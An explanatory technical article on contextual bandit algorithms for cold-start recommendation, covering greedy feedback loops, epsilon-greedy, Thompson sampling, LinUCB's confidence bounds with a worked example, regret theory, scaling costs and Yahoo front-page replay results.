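# Contextual bandits for cold-start recommendation: LinUCB, Thompson sampling and Monte Carlo dropout

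## The cold-start problem and contextual bandits

A recommender system chooses which items, such as news articles, videos or products, to show a user by predicting how the user will respond. Most systems base that prediction on records of past clicks, purchases, ratings and viewing times. Cold start occurs when a user or an item has little or no recorded feedback to base a prediction on. Large services face it every day because new users keep registering and new items keep arriving.

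Contextual bandit algorithms address the cold-start problem by treating each recommendation both as a service to the user and as an experiment whose result improves later recommendations. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) introduced LinUCB, which adds a bonus to the predicted reward of items on which data are scarce. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, chooses items by drawing at random from a probability distribution over possible models. Both methods need a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. Linear models have an exact formula for this uncertainty, but the deep neural networks that many large systems now use do not, so researchers have proposed several approximations, including Monte Carlo dropout.

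### New users and new items

User cold start occurs when the system has no history for a person, and item cold start occurs when almost nobody has had the chance to click on an item. *Cold-Start Recommendation towards the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2025) separates a strict form of either problem, with no interactions, from a milder form, with fewer interactions than some threshold. The threshold can be high. *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (Jeon, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), which studies Facebook's short videos, counts a video as cold until 10,000 users have seen it. Only about 1% of recommendations there end in a like, so a video's first hundred showings yield about one like on average.

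Collaborative filtering, one of the most common recommendation techniques, recommends what people with similar past behaviour have liked, or items that resemble the user's earlier choices because the same people liked both. Its data can be pictured as a table with one row per user, one column per item and a mark wherever a user has engaged with an item. A new user's row and a new item's column are empty, so there is nothing to compare with the other rows and columns. Matrix factorisation refines the technique by replacing every row and column with a short list of numbers. It infers those numbers mainly from which users and items have occurred together, as *Bridging the Semantic-Collaborative Gap* (2026) points out, so it has the same problem with new users and items.

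Li and colleagues observe that collaborative filtering works well when users' histories overlap substantially and the catalogue changes little. They worked on Yahoo's front page, where editors kept adding and removing articles and many visitors had no history. Content-based filtering, which matches an item's description to a user's profile, can recommend a new article, but it needs an existing profile and keeps recommending articles similar to those the user has already read.

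The cold-start problem can grow with a business, as it has at Pinterest, where people save images to themed boards. Part of Pinterest's system finds candidates to recommend by following a graph of links between images and the boards that contain them. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a significant amount of new content is no longer well connected to this graph. For instance, merchants upload whole product catalogues at once, before any user has saved the items.

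### The contextual bandit, round by round

The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts and must decide which levers to pull. In recommendation the arms are the K items that the system could show, and the play runs for T rounds. Each round has the same steps:

1. A user arrives, and the system observes the context, which is the features of the user and of the available items. A vector x holds these features for each arm.
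2. The system chooses one arm and shows that item.
3. The user responds, and the system records a reward for that arm, for example 1 for a click and 0 for none.
4. The system updates its estimates with this one observation.

The third step makes the problem hard because a news site never finds out whether the reader would have clicked on a headline it left out. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) calls this bandit feedback. Its example of full feedback is an investor who buys one stock and can look up in the evening how every other stock performed.

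The model simplifies real services by assuming that they show one item at a time, when most show a list, and that today's choice does not change what users will want tomorrow. Reinforcement learning drops the second assumption but is considerably more complex.

Regret measures how well an algorithm does. It is the reward lost, in total, by not always choosing the arm with the highest expected reward:

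R(T) = E[r\*(1) + r\*(2) + … + r\*(T)] − E[r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward the algorithm receives in round t, r\*(t) is the reward of the arm with the highest expected reward for that round's user, and E is the expected value. Regret therefore compares the algorithm with the best item for each user, which may differ from the item that is best on average. A live service cannot compute regret because the best item is unknown, so regret is used in theory and simulations.

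How fast regret grows matters most. Suppose the best article has a click-through rate of 5% and the system always shows one with 4%. The system loses an average of 0.01 clicks per round, or 10,000 clicks in a million rounds. This regret is linear because it grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. If an algorithm's regret instead grows with the square root of T, a hundredfold increase in rounds raises its total loss tenfold, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

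### The greedy policy and its feedback loop

A greedy policy always chooses the arm with the highest estimated reward. This causes problems in a recommender, which also produces its own training data, though it would be sensible in a system that only had to predict.

Suppose an established article has a known click-through rate of 4%, and a new article has a true rate of 5%. If the system shows the new article to 20 users as a trial, there is about a 36% chance that none of them clicks. The estimated rate for the new article would then be zero, so a greedy policy would show the established article from then on and never collect the data needed to correct the estimate. If three of the 20 users had clicked instead, the policy would have kept showing the new article, and the extra data would have pulled the estimate from 15% down towards 5%. The lasting errors are therefore underestimates, and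 they affect the items with the least data.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) explain this trap in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* using the idea of a decoy, a false model of the rewards that ranks the wrong arm highest but correctly predicts that arm's reward. The belief "new article 0%, established article 4%" is a decoy. It leads the system to show the established article, which does earn 4%, so every later observation agrees with the belief. They prove that, for any finite set of candidate models that includes a decoy, the greedy policy has a positive probability of getting stuck on it forever, which makes its expected regret linear. That probability may be very small, but *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) cites proofs that similar failures remain substantially likely even after many initial samples, so a longer trial period may not prevent them.

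Working systems show the same pattern. At Pinterest, Gudmundsson and colleagues found that ranking models tended to predict too little engagement for fresh content and too much for old content, partly because the models had come to depend on an item's past engagement, which is a strong predictor. Fresh content was therefore shown less often, which left even less data on it for training. Zhao and Zhao (2026) describe this loop in *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* as "exposure begets data and data begets exposure". At Pinterest, giving extra weight to the few fresh examples in the log was not enough to correct the problem.

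*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied how many good items such a loop hides on a large short-video platform. The experiment split both users and videos into two groups, so that what the system learned about a video in one group could not affect the other. One group kept the existing system. The other reserved some slots for new and rarely watched videos, and a video lost access to these slots once it had collected a set number of positive responses. With the reserved slots, the number of videos that went on to gather more than 100 further positive responses within a week was 119% higher, and the number that passed ten million within three months was 54% higher. Because these videos gained their later audience without the reserved slots, the results are good evidence that the original system had been overlooking potentially popular videos, not just filtering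 out weak ones.

### What features contribute

Without features, a system must learn about every user-item pair separately, because a click provides information about only one pair. With features, the system can apply what it learns from a click to other users and items. Suppose a model predicts clicks from combinations such as "young user, article about electronics". When a nineteen-year-old clicks on a review of a music player, the update raises the prediction for every such combination, even if the article has just been published and the user has just registered and entered an age. Li and colleagues give this as the reason why a contextual bandit can find good articles sooner, especially for new users and new articles. Which predictions a click affects depends on the model. If each article has its own separate weights, a click informs predictions for similar users but not for similar articles.

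A recommender that uses features still needs to experiment. Two reviews of the same music player can have identical features and very different appeal, and Li and colleagues note that content alone is generally a poor guide to popularity. Features give the recommender a starting estimate of an item's appeal, which it can correct only by showing the item to users.

Contexts can, however, weaken the case against the greedy policy. Slivkins and colleagues find that the greedy policy succeeds in linear contextual bandits if the contexts are diverse enough. The intuition is that when users differ widely, an arm that looks poor for most of them will look best for some, so the policy keeps collecting data on it without deliberate exploration. The policy may fail if the contexts vary along only a few dimensions, and it usually fails if the rewards don't follow a simple parametric form such as linearity.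 Large experiments have also given mixed results, with the greedy policy doing well in some. Whether a service needs deliberate exploration is therefore partly an empirical question about its users and features.

### Epsilon-greedy exploration

The simplest way out of the loop is to sometimes choose at random. An epsilon-greedy policy makes the greedy choice in most rounds, but in a fixed fraction epsilon of rounds it picks any of the K arms with equal probability, so no item is permanently excluded.

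The drawback is that the random picks ignore the data collected so far. Items that thousands of users have already ignored get as many random showings as items nobody has seen. With epsilon at 10% and 1,000 items, each item gets on average one random showing per 10,000 rounds, so an article with a true click-through rate of 5% gets about one click from random showings every 200,000 rounds.

A fixed epsilon also leads to linear regret, because the random rounds continue to lose clicks even once there is nothing left to learn. Epsilon-greedy keeps trying every arm, so its estimates converge to the true values. Jeon and colleagues take linear regret to mean that an algorithm will never identify the best arm, which is too strong a claim for epsilon-greedy. Li and colleagues note that the remedy is to shrink epsilon over time at a suitable rate.

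Random exploration is still popular. Che and McInerney (2025), in *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration*, attribute this to its being easy to engineer and working with any prediction model, since it needs only a ranking from the model. A related method, explore-then-commit, does all its random exploration at the start and acts greedily afterwards.

### Epistemic uncertainty

To do better than random picks, an algorithm needs to track which estimates are unreliable. Suppose users have clicked one item once in 10 showings and another 1,000 times in 10,000 showings. Both items have an estimated click-through rate of 10%, and the next user's response is equally hard to predict for each, with a 90% chance of no click. This randomness is in the outcome itself, so more data won't reduce it.

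The estimates, however, differ greatly in reliability. The standard error of a click-through rate p after n showings is roughly the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which is 9.5 percentage points for the item with 10 showings and 0.3 points for the item with 10,000. The first item's true rate could easily be 2% or 25%, while the second's is almost certainly between 9% and 11%. This kind of uncertainty, which more data would reduce, is called epistemic uncertainty. It is the only kind that should guide exploration, because showing an item in order to learn about it is useful only if the extra data would reduce the uncertainty.

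Much of this uncertainty disappears early. In *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) track the spread of plausible satisfaction rates for each new video in Google's short-video system. They found that the spread changes fastest over the first few hundred showings, so their statistics have to update with little delay. Many production systems store only a single number per prediction, with no measure of spread. Jeon and colleagues observe that this amounts to treating every prediction as completely certain, whether it is based on ten showings or ten million.

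### Optimism and random draws

An upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm adds a bonus to each arm's estimated reward and chooses the arm with the highest total. The bonus is larger when the estimate is more uncertain. Suppose item A has one click in 10 showings, item B has 1,200 clicks in 10,000, and the bonus is two standard errors. A greedy policy would keep showing B, because its estimated click-through rate is 12% and A's is 10%. With the bonus, A scores 29% and B less than 13%, so the algorithm shows A. If A's true rate is 10%, its bonus shrinks as data accumulate, and after roughly 500 showings its score falls below B's and the algorithm switches back to B. Those showings produce about ten fewer clicks than B would have. If A's true rate is 15%, its estimate approaches 15% and the algorithm stays with A. LinUCB applies the same principle to a linear model of the features, where the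 bonus depends on how much data exist for similar contexts.

Thompson sampling reaches a similar balance by sampling at random. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the model's parameters, and updates it with data to get a posterior. In each round it draws one set of parameters from the posterior and chooses the arm that is best under those parameters. The draws for item B all fall close to 12%, while those for item A vary widely, so the algorithm chooses A in roughly half of the rounds, depending on the prior. After A has been shown 1,000 times at a steady 10%, its draws vary less, and the algorithm chooses it in only two or three rounds in a hundred. Each item is thus shown in proportion to the probability that it is the best. Two users with identical features may also see different items, whereas a UCB algorithm shows both of them the same one until its estimates change.

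In theory both ideas beat a fixed epsilon, because their regret in the standard multi-armed bandit grows no faster than about the square root of T. Su and colleagues caution that it is unclear how far such guarantees carry over to industrial systems, where feedback is noisy and late, and simulations by Che and McInerney support that caution. In one set of simulations based on Netflix ratings, the algorithm assigned one of 10 new items to each of about 5,000 simulated users and could update only between batches. When the users came in ten equal batches, showing random items to the first batch and choosing greedily afterwards gave an average regret of 0.062, against 0.111 for Thompson sampling and 0.127 for the best fixed epsilon. When the first batch held only 2% of the users, it was too small to learn from, and Thompson sampling had a lower average regret than the random-then-greedy method,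 0.124 against 0.145.

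## How LinUCB computes its confidence bound

LinUCB assumes that expected reward is a weighted sum of the features, which gives the width of its confidence interval an exact formula. Li and colleagues describe two versions. In the simpler one, the disjoint model, each arm has its own weights:

expected reward = x'theta

Here x holds the d features, theta holds d unknown weights, and x'theta is the sum of each feature times its weight. Suppose the features are (1, s), where s is 1 for a sports reader and 0 for any other visitor. Weights of 0.2 and 0.3 then mean that 50% of sports readers click on the article and 20% of other visitors do.

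### The algorithm, line by line

LinUCB keeps two running statistics for each arm. A is a d-by-d matrix that summarises which kinds of user have seen the item, and b is a vector of d numbers that summarises which kinds have clicked on it. Each round has five steps:

1. Observe the feature vector x for every available arm. If an arm is new, set its A to the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) and its b to zero.
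2. Estimate each arm's weights as theta = A⁻¹b.
3. Give each arm the score x'theta + alpha √(x'A⁻¹x).
4. Show the arm with the highest score and observe the reward r.
5. For that arm only, add xx' to A and r times x to b.

The term xx' is the table of products of every pair of features. When an item is shown but not clicked, b stays the same but A still grows, so the bonus falls as much as it would after a click. The only parameter to set is alpha, which scales the bonus.

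Step 2 is ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with an added penalty. It minimizes the sum of squared prediction errors plus the squared length of the weight vector theta. Setting the derivative to zero gives the equation A theta = b, where A is the identity matrix plus the sum of all the xx' terms. The identity matrix comes from the penalty. Without it, a new article's A would be all zeros and have no inverse, so the algorithm couldn't compute an estimate or a bonus.

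With the penalty, a new article has an estimated reward of zero for everyone and a bonus of alpha times the length of x. The penalty also pulls later estimates towards zero. If the first sports reader to see an article clicks on it, the estimate for sports readers becomes 0.67, not 1.

### A worked example

Suppose alpha is 1 and a site has shown an established article to 10 sports readers, 5 of whom clicked, and 10 other visitors, 2 of whom clicked. A then has the rows (21, 10) and (10, 11), and b is (7, 5). The 21 is the total number of showings plus one, and the 11 is the number of showings to sports readers plus one. The entries of b are the total number of clicks and the number from sports readers.

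Solving for the weights gives theta = (0.206, 0.267). The estimate for a sports reader is their sum, 0.473, which is slightly below the observed 50% because of the penalty. The bonus is √(12/131) = 0.303, so the score is 0.776.

Editors now add a new article, and the next few visitors are sports readers who do not click on it. The scores develop as follows:

| Visitor | Established article | New article, not yet shown | New article after one showing | New article after two showings |
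|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports reader | 0.776 | 1.414 | 0.816 | 0.632 |
| Other visitor | 0.496 | 1.000 | 0.816 | 0.775 |

The first two sports readers see the new article, and the third sees the established one. If the next visitor is not a sports reader, the new article still has the higher score, 0.775 to 0.496, because two sports readers' responses reveal little about other readers. A greedy policy would have compared only the estimates, 0 for the new article and 0.473 for the established one, and never shown the new article to a sports reader.

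LinUCB can also show the new article to sports readers again. If only sports readers arrive and half of them keep clicking on the established article, that article's bonus shrinks until its score drops below 0.632, which takes about 40 more showings.

### The geometry of the width

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) derives the bonus geometrically. The weight vectors v for which (v − theta)'A(v − theta) is at most alpha squared form an ellipsoid centred on the estimate theta, and LinUCB treats them as the plausible values of the true weights. It scores each item by the highest reward that any of these vectors predicts for the item's features x, which is x'theta + alpha √(x'A⁻¹x).

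The ellipsoid is narrow in directions with a lot of data and wide elsewhere. After two showings to sports readers, the new article's ellipsoid is an ellipse that extends 0.45 from its centre in the direction (1, 1) and 1.0 in the direction (1, −1). The two showings without a click limit the sum of the two weights, which is the click-through rate among sports readers. They hardly limit the first weight alone, since other visitors might like the article even though sports readers do not. The bonus for other visitors is therefore still 0.775.

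If the features only identify the item, with a 1 in that item's position and zeros elsewhere, the problem becomes a bandit without context. The bonus is then alpha/√(n + 1), where n is the number of times the item has been shown. It shrinks at the same rate as the standard error of a click-through rate.

### The hybrid model

In the disjoint model, data on one article never affect the estimates for another. A site might have found that sports readers like nearly every sports article, and the next sports article would still start from zero. The hybrid model fixes this by adding shared coefficients:

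expected reward = z'beta + x'theta

The vector z describes the combination of user and article. All articles share the same beta, while each article still has its own theta. For Yahoo, Li and colleagues built z from the 36 products of six user features and six article features, and used only the six user features as x.

A new article's own weights start at zero, so its first estimate is z'beta, with beta learned entirely from other articles. Its bonus is alpha √(z'A₀⁻¹z + x'x), where A₀ is the counterpart of A for the shared coefficients. The first term becomes small once the data include many similar combinations. The second is as large as in the disjoint model, so the new article still gets a trial even though it starts with an informed estimate.

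This matters most when alpha is small. With alpha at 0.25 in the worked example, the disjoint model gives the new article a score of 0.354 for a sports reader and the established article 0.549. As long as half of sports readers kept clicking on the established article, LinUCB would never show them the new one. If well-estimated shared coefficients predict a click-through rate of 40% for sports readers and 20% for others, the new article starts at about 0.75 and the established one at about 0.57, so LinUCB shows the new article.

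To separate the effects of the shared and individual weights, the algorithm keeps another matrix, B, for each article, which holds the summed products of x and z. It estimates an article's own weights as A⁻¹(b − B beta), fitting them to what the shared coefficients leave unexplained. This gives the same result as one large ridge regression on all the weights. With 20 articles, that regression would have 156 unknowns, but the algorithm only inverts 36 × 36 and 6 × 6 matrices. When editors withdraw an article, the algorithm stops using that article's own statistics but keeps its contribution to the shared coefficients.

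In *Linear Contextual Bandits with Hybrid Payoff*, Das and Sinha (2024) compared their own hybrid variant with a version that had only shared weights and a version that had only individual weights. The version with only individual weights had the lowest regret in one setting, with the hybrid a close second. In all the other settings, including a real-world dataset, the hybrid had significantly lower regret, and its regret rose much more slowly as the number of arms increased.

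### The cost of updating and inverting A

Inverting a d-by-d matrix takes on the order of d³ operations, and computing one bonus from the inverse takes d². Li and colleagues suggested updating A after every showing but recomputing the inverse only periodically. Many later implementations use the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates the inverse directly:

new A⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − (A⁻¹x)(A⁻¹x)' / (1 + x'A⁻¹x)

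This gives the exact inverse in about d² operations. A round then takes about Kd² operations, nearly all of them to score the K arms.

Memory is the other constraint, because every arm needs its own matrix. Each matrix holds 36 numbers with six features and 6.25 million with 2,500. At four bytes per number, storing the larger matrix for each of 1,000 items takes about 25 gigabytes. *Scalable LinUCB* (Shustova, Samsonov and colleagues, 2025) reports reaching this limit on Amazon shopping data, where exact LinUCB could run with 900 and 2,500 features but not with 4,900.

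Their alternative stores A⁻¹ as a diagonal matrix plus a correction built from a small number r of vectors, so the memory needed per arm grows with dr instead of d². It matched exact LinUCB's hit rate (how often the recommendations included an item the user chose) at both smaller sizes. Its hit rate rose from 0.034 with 2,500 features to 0.050 with 16,900, so the memory limit had been reducing accuracy. The approximation keeps LinUCB's regret guarantee only if r vectors can represent the correction exactly, which may not hold for real data.

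A system can also save time by updating its model less often. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, update theirs only when the determinant of A, a single number that grows as data accumulate, has increased by a fixed factor. The number of updates therefore rises only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. In their two-dimensional experiment, this took about 350 times less computation for similar regret.

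### Why adaptive choice breaks the original formula

Li and colleagues give a formula for alpha that is meant to keep the true expected reward within the bonus of the estimate with probability at least 1 − delta:

alpha = 1 + √(ln(2/delta)/2)

With delta at 5%, alpha is 2.36. The formula has two parts because the estimate has two sources of error. The 1 accounts for the ridge penalty, which pulls the weights towards zero and shifts the estimate by at most √(x'A⁻¹x) if the true weight vector has length 1 or less.

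The square root accounts for randomness in the clicks. This randomness produces an error equal to a weighted sum of the random parts of the past rewards, and the squared weights sum to at most x'A⁻¹x. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent, bounded variables can differ from its mean, implies that the error exceeds c√(x'A⁻¹x) with probability at most 2exp(−2c²). Setting this probability equal to delta and solving for c gives the square root in the formula.

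The inequality requires the rewards to be independent once the feature vectors are given, but LinUCB uses past rewards to decide what to show next. In the worked example, the new article lost its place with sports readers after two missing clicks, but would have kept it after two clicks. Estimates that are too low therefore tend to last longer than those that are too high, as they do under a greedy policy. The amount of data depends on the rewards, which a fixed-sample formula does not account for. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues name Li and colleagues among several authors who made this mistake.

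### Two repairs and their regret bounds

Chu, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions*, changed the algorithm so that the independence assumption holds. Their version, SupLinUCB, sorts past rounds into about ln T levels and computes each level's estimates only from that level's rounds. In each round it starts at the first level with all K arms and proceeds as follows:

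- If some arm's bonus exceeds the level's threshold (1/2 at the first level, 1/4 at the second, and so on), it shows that arm and files the result under that level.
- If every bonus is below the threshold, it discards the arms whose scores are clearly too low and moves on to the next level.
- If every bonus is below 1/√T, it shows the arm with the highest score and files the result nowhere.

Within a level, the algorithm uses the bonuses to decide whether to collect another data point. The bonuses depend on the features but not on that level's rewards, so the rewards at each level are independent given the features, and Hoeffding's inequality applies. The drawback is that every estimate ignores most of the data. *Squeeze All* (2022) calls such phased algorithms impractical, and Chu and colleagues themselves say that ordinary LinUCB is probably sufficient in practice.

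Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues kept the algorithm's basic form and replaced the inequality. They proved a bound for sums in which each feature vector may depend on all earlier rewards. With the ridge penalty used here, it gives

alpha = R √(2 ln(√det(A)/delta)) + S

where det(A) is the determinant of A, R measures the noise (1/2 for rewards between 0 and 1) and S is an upper limit on the length of the true weight vector. For the established article in the worked example, with S at 1 and delta at 5%, this alpha is 2.65, compared with 2.36 from the original formula. It also covers every round and every feature vector at once, so the correction costs little here. The required alpha does grow with the data and the number of features. With six features, feature vectors of length at most 1 and 10,000 showings, it can reach about 4.6.

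If the confidence intervals are valid, the regret in any round is at most twice the chosen arm's bonus. The best arm's true reward is no higher than its score, and LinUCB chooses the arm with the highest score. The chosen arm's score exceeds its true reward by at most twice its bonus, so the best arm's true reward cannot exceed the chosen arm's by more than that.

Second, the bonuses cannot stay large. Each showing multiplies det(A) by 1 + x'A⁻¹x, as when the new article's determinant went from 1 to 3 to 5 in the worked example. Because det(A) can only grow to about (T/d)^d, the widths √(x'A⁻¹x) add up to at most about √(2dT ln(T/d)) over T rounds. Multiplying this sum by twice alpha gives the regret bound. The bound from Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues is larger than the one from Chu and colleagues by a factor of about √d, because only the former's alpha grows with √d.

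Both bounds are for a model in which all arms share one weight vector, but they make different assumptions about the menu, the list of items on offer in each round. Chu and colleagues assume that the menu does not depend on earlier results, which is false if editors withdraw articles that few people click on. Jin (2026), in *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linear Contextual Bandits with Arbitrary Adaptive Action Sets*, proved that menus that depend on earlier results can make the problem harder for any algorithm, and found an algorithm that nearly reaches the new limit. That algorithm is far too slow to use because it has to enumerate an enormous family of possible corrections to its estimates.

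| Result | Can the menu depend on earlier results? | Regret, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| LinUCB with the alpha of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues | Yes | d √T log T |
| SupLinUCB, from Chu and colleagues | No | √(dT), times a power of log(KT) |
| Lower limit for any algorithm, from Chu and colleagues | No | √(dT) |
| Lower limit for any algorithm when K is at most d, from Jin | Yes | K^(1/4) √(dT) |

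These results describe how regret grows but give little indication of how many clicks a site would lose. With six features and a million rounds, the full formula of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues guarantees a regret below about 184,000 clicks. A site with a click-through rate of 5% would receive only 50,000 clicks in that time, so the bound is too loose to be useful at that scale.

### Choosing alpha

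In practice, engineers tune alpha. Li and colleagues warned that their formula for it could give needlessly large values. The formula never gives less than 1.59, so its guarantee doesn't cover the worked example, where alpha is 1. Even 1 is large for a site with click-through rates of around 5%. The bonus for one kind of user is roughly alpha/√n, where n is the number of showings, so with alpha at 1 it takes 10,000 showings to bring the bonus down to one percentage point.

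Theory and simulations suggest that the values of alpha needed for a guarantee lead to too much exploration. *Truncated LinUCB for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2022) constructs problems in which LinUCB's regret grows with d² log² T, while the regret of a version that stops exploring after a suitable time grows only with d log T. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues (2026), in *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?*, simulated a problem with ten features and tried six values of alpha. Regret was lowest at a quarter of the value needed for a valid confidence set. It was about 40% lower than at the full value, even though the ellipsoid did not contain the true weights in about three quarters of the rounds.

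They also proved that, in problems like this one, regret grows more slowly than T for any fixed alpha above zero. The proof requires the possible feature vectors to form a smoothly curved shape, such as a ball, so that a small change in the estimate always changes the choice slightly. A fixed list of items doesn't form such a shape, so a small change in the estimate usually leaves the recommender's choice the same.

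Ben Yahmed and colleagues show that on a diamond-shaped set with four corners, nearly half of all runs never try the best option when alpha is at or below 3/16, however long the runs last. The new article in the worked example could also go untried. Suppose the site uses the disjoint model, only sports readers arrive, and half of them keep clicking on the established article. That article's score then settles at about 0.5, while the new article's stays at 1.414 times alpha. If alpha is below about 0.35, the new article is never shown. A more varied audience reduces the risk, as it does for a greedy policy.

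### Where LinUCB fails

LinUCB's bonus measures how much data there is, not how well the model fits, because A contains features and no rewards. Suppose sports readers click an article 10% of the time in the daytime and never in the evening, while everyone else clicks it 10% of the time in the evening and never in the daytime. If the four cases are equally common, the best linear model with a constant term and the features "sports reader" and "evening" predicts 5% in every case. More data will not correct that prediction, but the bonus shrinks as if the model were correct.

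Adding a feature for the combination of the two traits would solve this problem, if someone thought of it. Generalised linear bandits, which *Optimal Regret for Single Index Bandits* (2026) reviews, pass the weighted sum through a known curve, such as an S-shaped one that keeps predictions between 0 and 1. Such a curve only rescales the sum, so it would not help with the sports article. More flexible successors include KernelUCB, which compares each case with similar past cases, and NeuralUCB, which uses a neural network. Loh, Sinha and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Practical Algorithm for Feature-Rich, Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* that KernelUCB's computing time grows with the cube of the number of observations, which limits its practical use.

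Poor features cause a similar failure. If two groups with opposite tastes have the same feature vector, LinUCB learns their average and shows both groups the same article. It then loses clicks at a constant rate compared with a system that could tell the groups apart.

More detailed features reduce this problem but make cold start slower. In the worked example, showing the article twice to sports readers barely reduced the uncertainty about how other visitors would respond. With a thousand distinct kinds of user and a disjoint model, a new article would need a separate trial with each kind. Li and colleagues therefore compressed more than 1,000 raw user features into six numbers, which kept learning fast and storage small but discarded many differences between users.

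Changing tastes are a problem because A and b give every past showing the same weight. Suppose an article has been shown 10,000 times with a click-through rate of 5%, and its true rate then falls to 2%. After another 1,000 showings, the estimate is still 4.7%, and the bonus is too small to reflect any doubt about it. Loh and colleagues address this by basing predictions on recent examples of similar items. They reason that demand for skis and snowboards rises and falls together, so a click on one is evidence about the other. Their method also uses item features to make a starting estimate for new items.

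LinUCB's lack of randomness is a weakness when feedback is delayed. In the worked example, if a service updates its model in batches and 1,000 sports readers arrive before the first update, all 1,000 see the new article, although two showings without a click would have been enough to switch back.

Huang and Lin study this situation, in which rewards arrive in piles. They prove a regret bound for LinUCB with piled rewards and propose a variant that uses provisional values, called pseudo-rewards, until the real rewards arrive. A depends only on the features, so the system can update it as soon as it shows an item. This alone would lower the new article's bonus to 0.632 after two showings. But updating A without b treats every pending showing as a failure, which lowers the estimates of items that users like. Adding a pseudo-reward to b offsets this.

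## How LinUCB performs on sparse data and new users

Running LinUCB and a simpler algorithm on live visitors is the most direct way to compare them, but live tests are expensive and a poor algorithm loses the site clicks. Testing on old logs is cheaper, but the logs contain the user's response only to the item the site showed, which may not be the one LinUCB would have chosen.

### Replay evaluation

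Li and colleagues solved this problem for Yahoo with a log in which the site had picked every article at random. Li, Chu and colleagues (2011), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, examine the method, called replay evaluation, in detail. It goes through the log one event at a time:

1. Give the algorithm the user's features and the list of available articles, and see which article it chooses.
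2. If the choice matches the article in the log, reveal whether the user clicked, let the algorithm update its estimates, and count the event.
3. If the choice differs, discard the event and leave the algorithm's estimates as they were.

At the end, the algorithm's click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of counted events.

Random logging makes this estimate unbiased. The site chose each of the K articles with equal probability, so every visitor has a 1/K chance of producing a match, whichever article the algorithm prefers and whether or not the visitor would have clicked. The counted events are therefore a random sample of visitors. Matches in an ordinary recommender's log are not. If the site had shown a sports article mainly to sports readers, most matches for that article would involve sports readers, and it would look more popular than it is among visitors in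 general.

However, replay discards all but one event in K. Yahoo's pool held about 20 articles at a time, so a log of 36 million events leaves about 1.8 million. With a catalogue of 100,000 items, a log of the same size would leave 360. At a click-through rate of 5%, that is about 18 clicks, and the standard error would be 1.1 percentage points, which is larger than most differences between algorithms. The algorithm would also have to learn about 100,000 items from only 360 observations. Collecting such a log would require showing users random items from a large catalogue, which are usually poor recommendations.

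Even with a small catalogue, "unbiased" only means that the average over many replays is correct. In a counterexample from the 2011 paper, an algorithm uses the first visitor to choose either a good article or a bad one and then shows it forever, so every replay gives a result far from the average. Practical algorithms vary less. When Li and colleagues replayed LinUCB 100 times on random halves of a log with over four million visits, the standard deviation of its click-through rate was 1.1% of the mean, compared with 2.4% for epsilon-greedy.

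They also checked replay against live traffic. For a policy that did not learn from the replayed events, the two click-through rates were very close on each of ten days, once they counted a user's repeated views of an article as one. The check was looser for learning algorithms. Unrecorded business rules sometimes forced an article onto the page, so they could only test whether replay estimates were off by the same factor for different algorithms. A slope of 1 would have meant that they were, and the fitted slopes were 1.02 and 1.11 in the two comparisons. None of these live algorithms was LinUCB, and gaps of a few per cent in a replay deserve some caution.

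*Designing for the Next Click* (2026) calls offline comparison of contextual bandits "inherently infeasible". This is true of most logs, but too strong for logs of randomly chosen recommendations. The paper instead reports a live test of almost two weeks, in which LinUCB ordered the rows of products on a shop's pages. LinUCB matched or beat a fixed order on every commercial measure. Because the fixed order did not learn, the test can't separate the benefit of exploration from that of using click data.

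### The Yahoo front-page test

Li and colleagues tested algorithms for choosing the featured article on Yahoo's front page, using random traffic from May 2009. They tuned each algorithm on about 4.7 million events from one day, then ran it once on about 36 million events from a later week (the paper's abstract says over 33 million).

The six user features came from gender, age, location and about 1,000 categories of past activity on Yahoo's sites. The researchers used random traffic from the previous September to fit a model of which users click on which articles, then grouped users with similar predicted tastes into five clusters. Five features measure how strongly a user belongs to each cluster, and the sixth is a constant 1.

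The test imitated a site that splits its visitors into a learning bucket, normally the smaller one, and a deployment bucket. The algorithm explores in the learning bucket, while in the deployment bucket the site greedily shows each visitor the article with the highest current estimate. The click-through rate in the deployment bucket measures how good the learned estimates are, whereas the rate in the learning bucket also reflects the clicks lost to exploration. To imitate scarce data, the researchers let the algorithms learn from only a random fraction of the events but used all the events to measure click-through rates.

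The table gives click-through rates in the deployment bucket relative to random choice, so 1.5 means 50% more clicks than random articles would get.

| Share of data used for learning | Epsilon-greedy, no features | UCB, no features | Disjoint LinUCB | Hybrid LinUCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.596 | 1.594 | 1.795 | 1.730 |
| 30% | 1.541 | 1.582 | 1.719 | 1.691 |
| 20% | 1.549 | 1.569 | 1.714 | 1.708 |
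| 10% | 1.465 | 1.541 | 1.655 | 1.675 |
| 5% | 1.409 | 1.541 | 1.574 | 1.588 |
| 1% | 1.234 | 1.354 | 1.382 | 1.482 |

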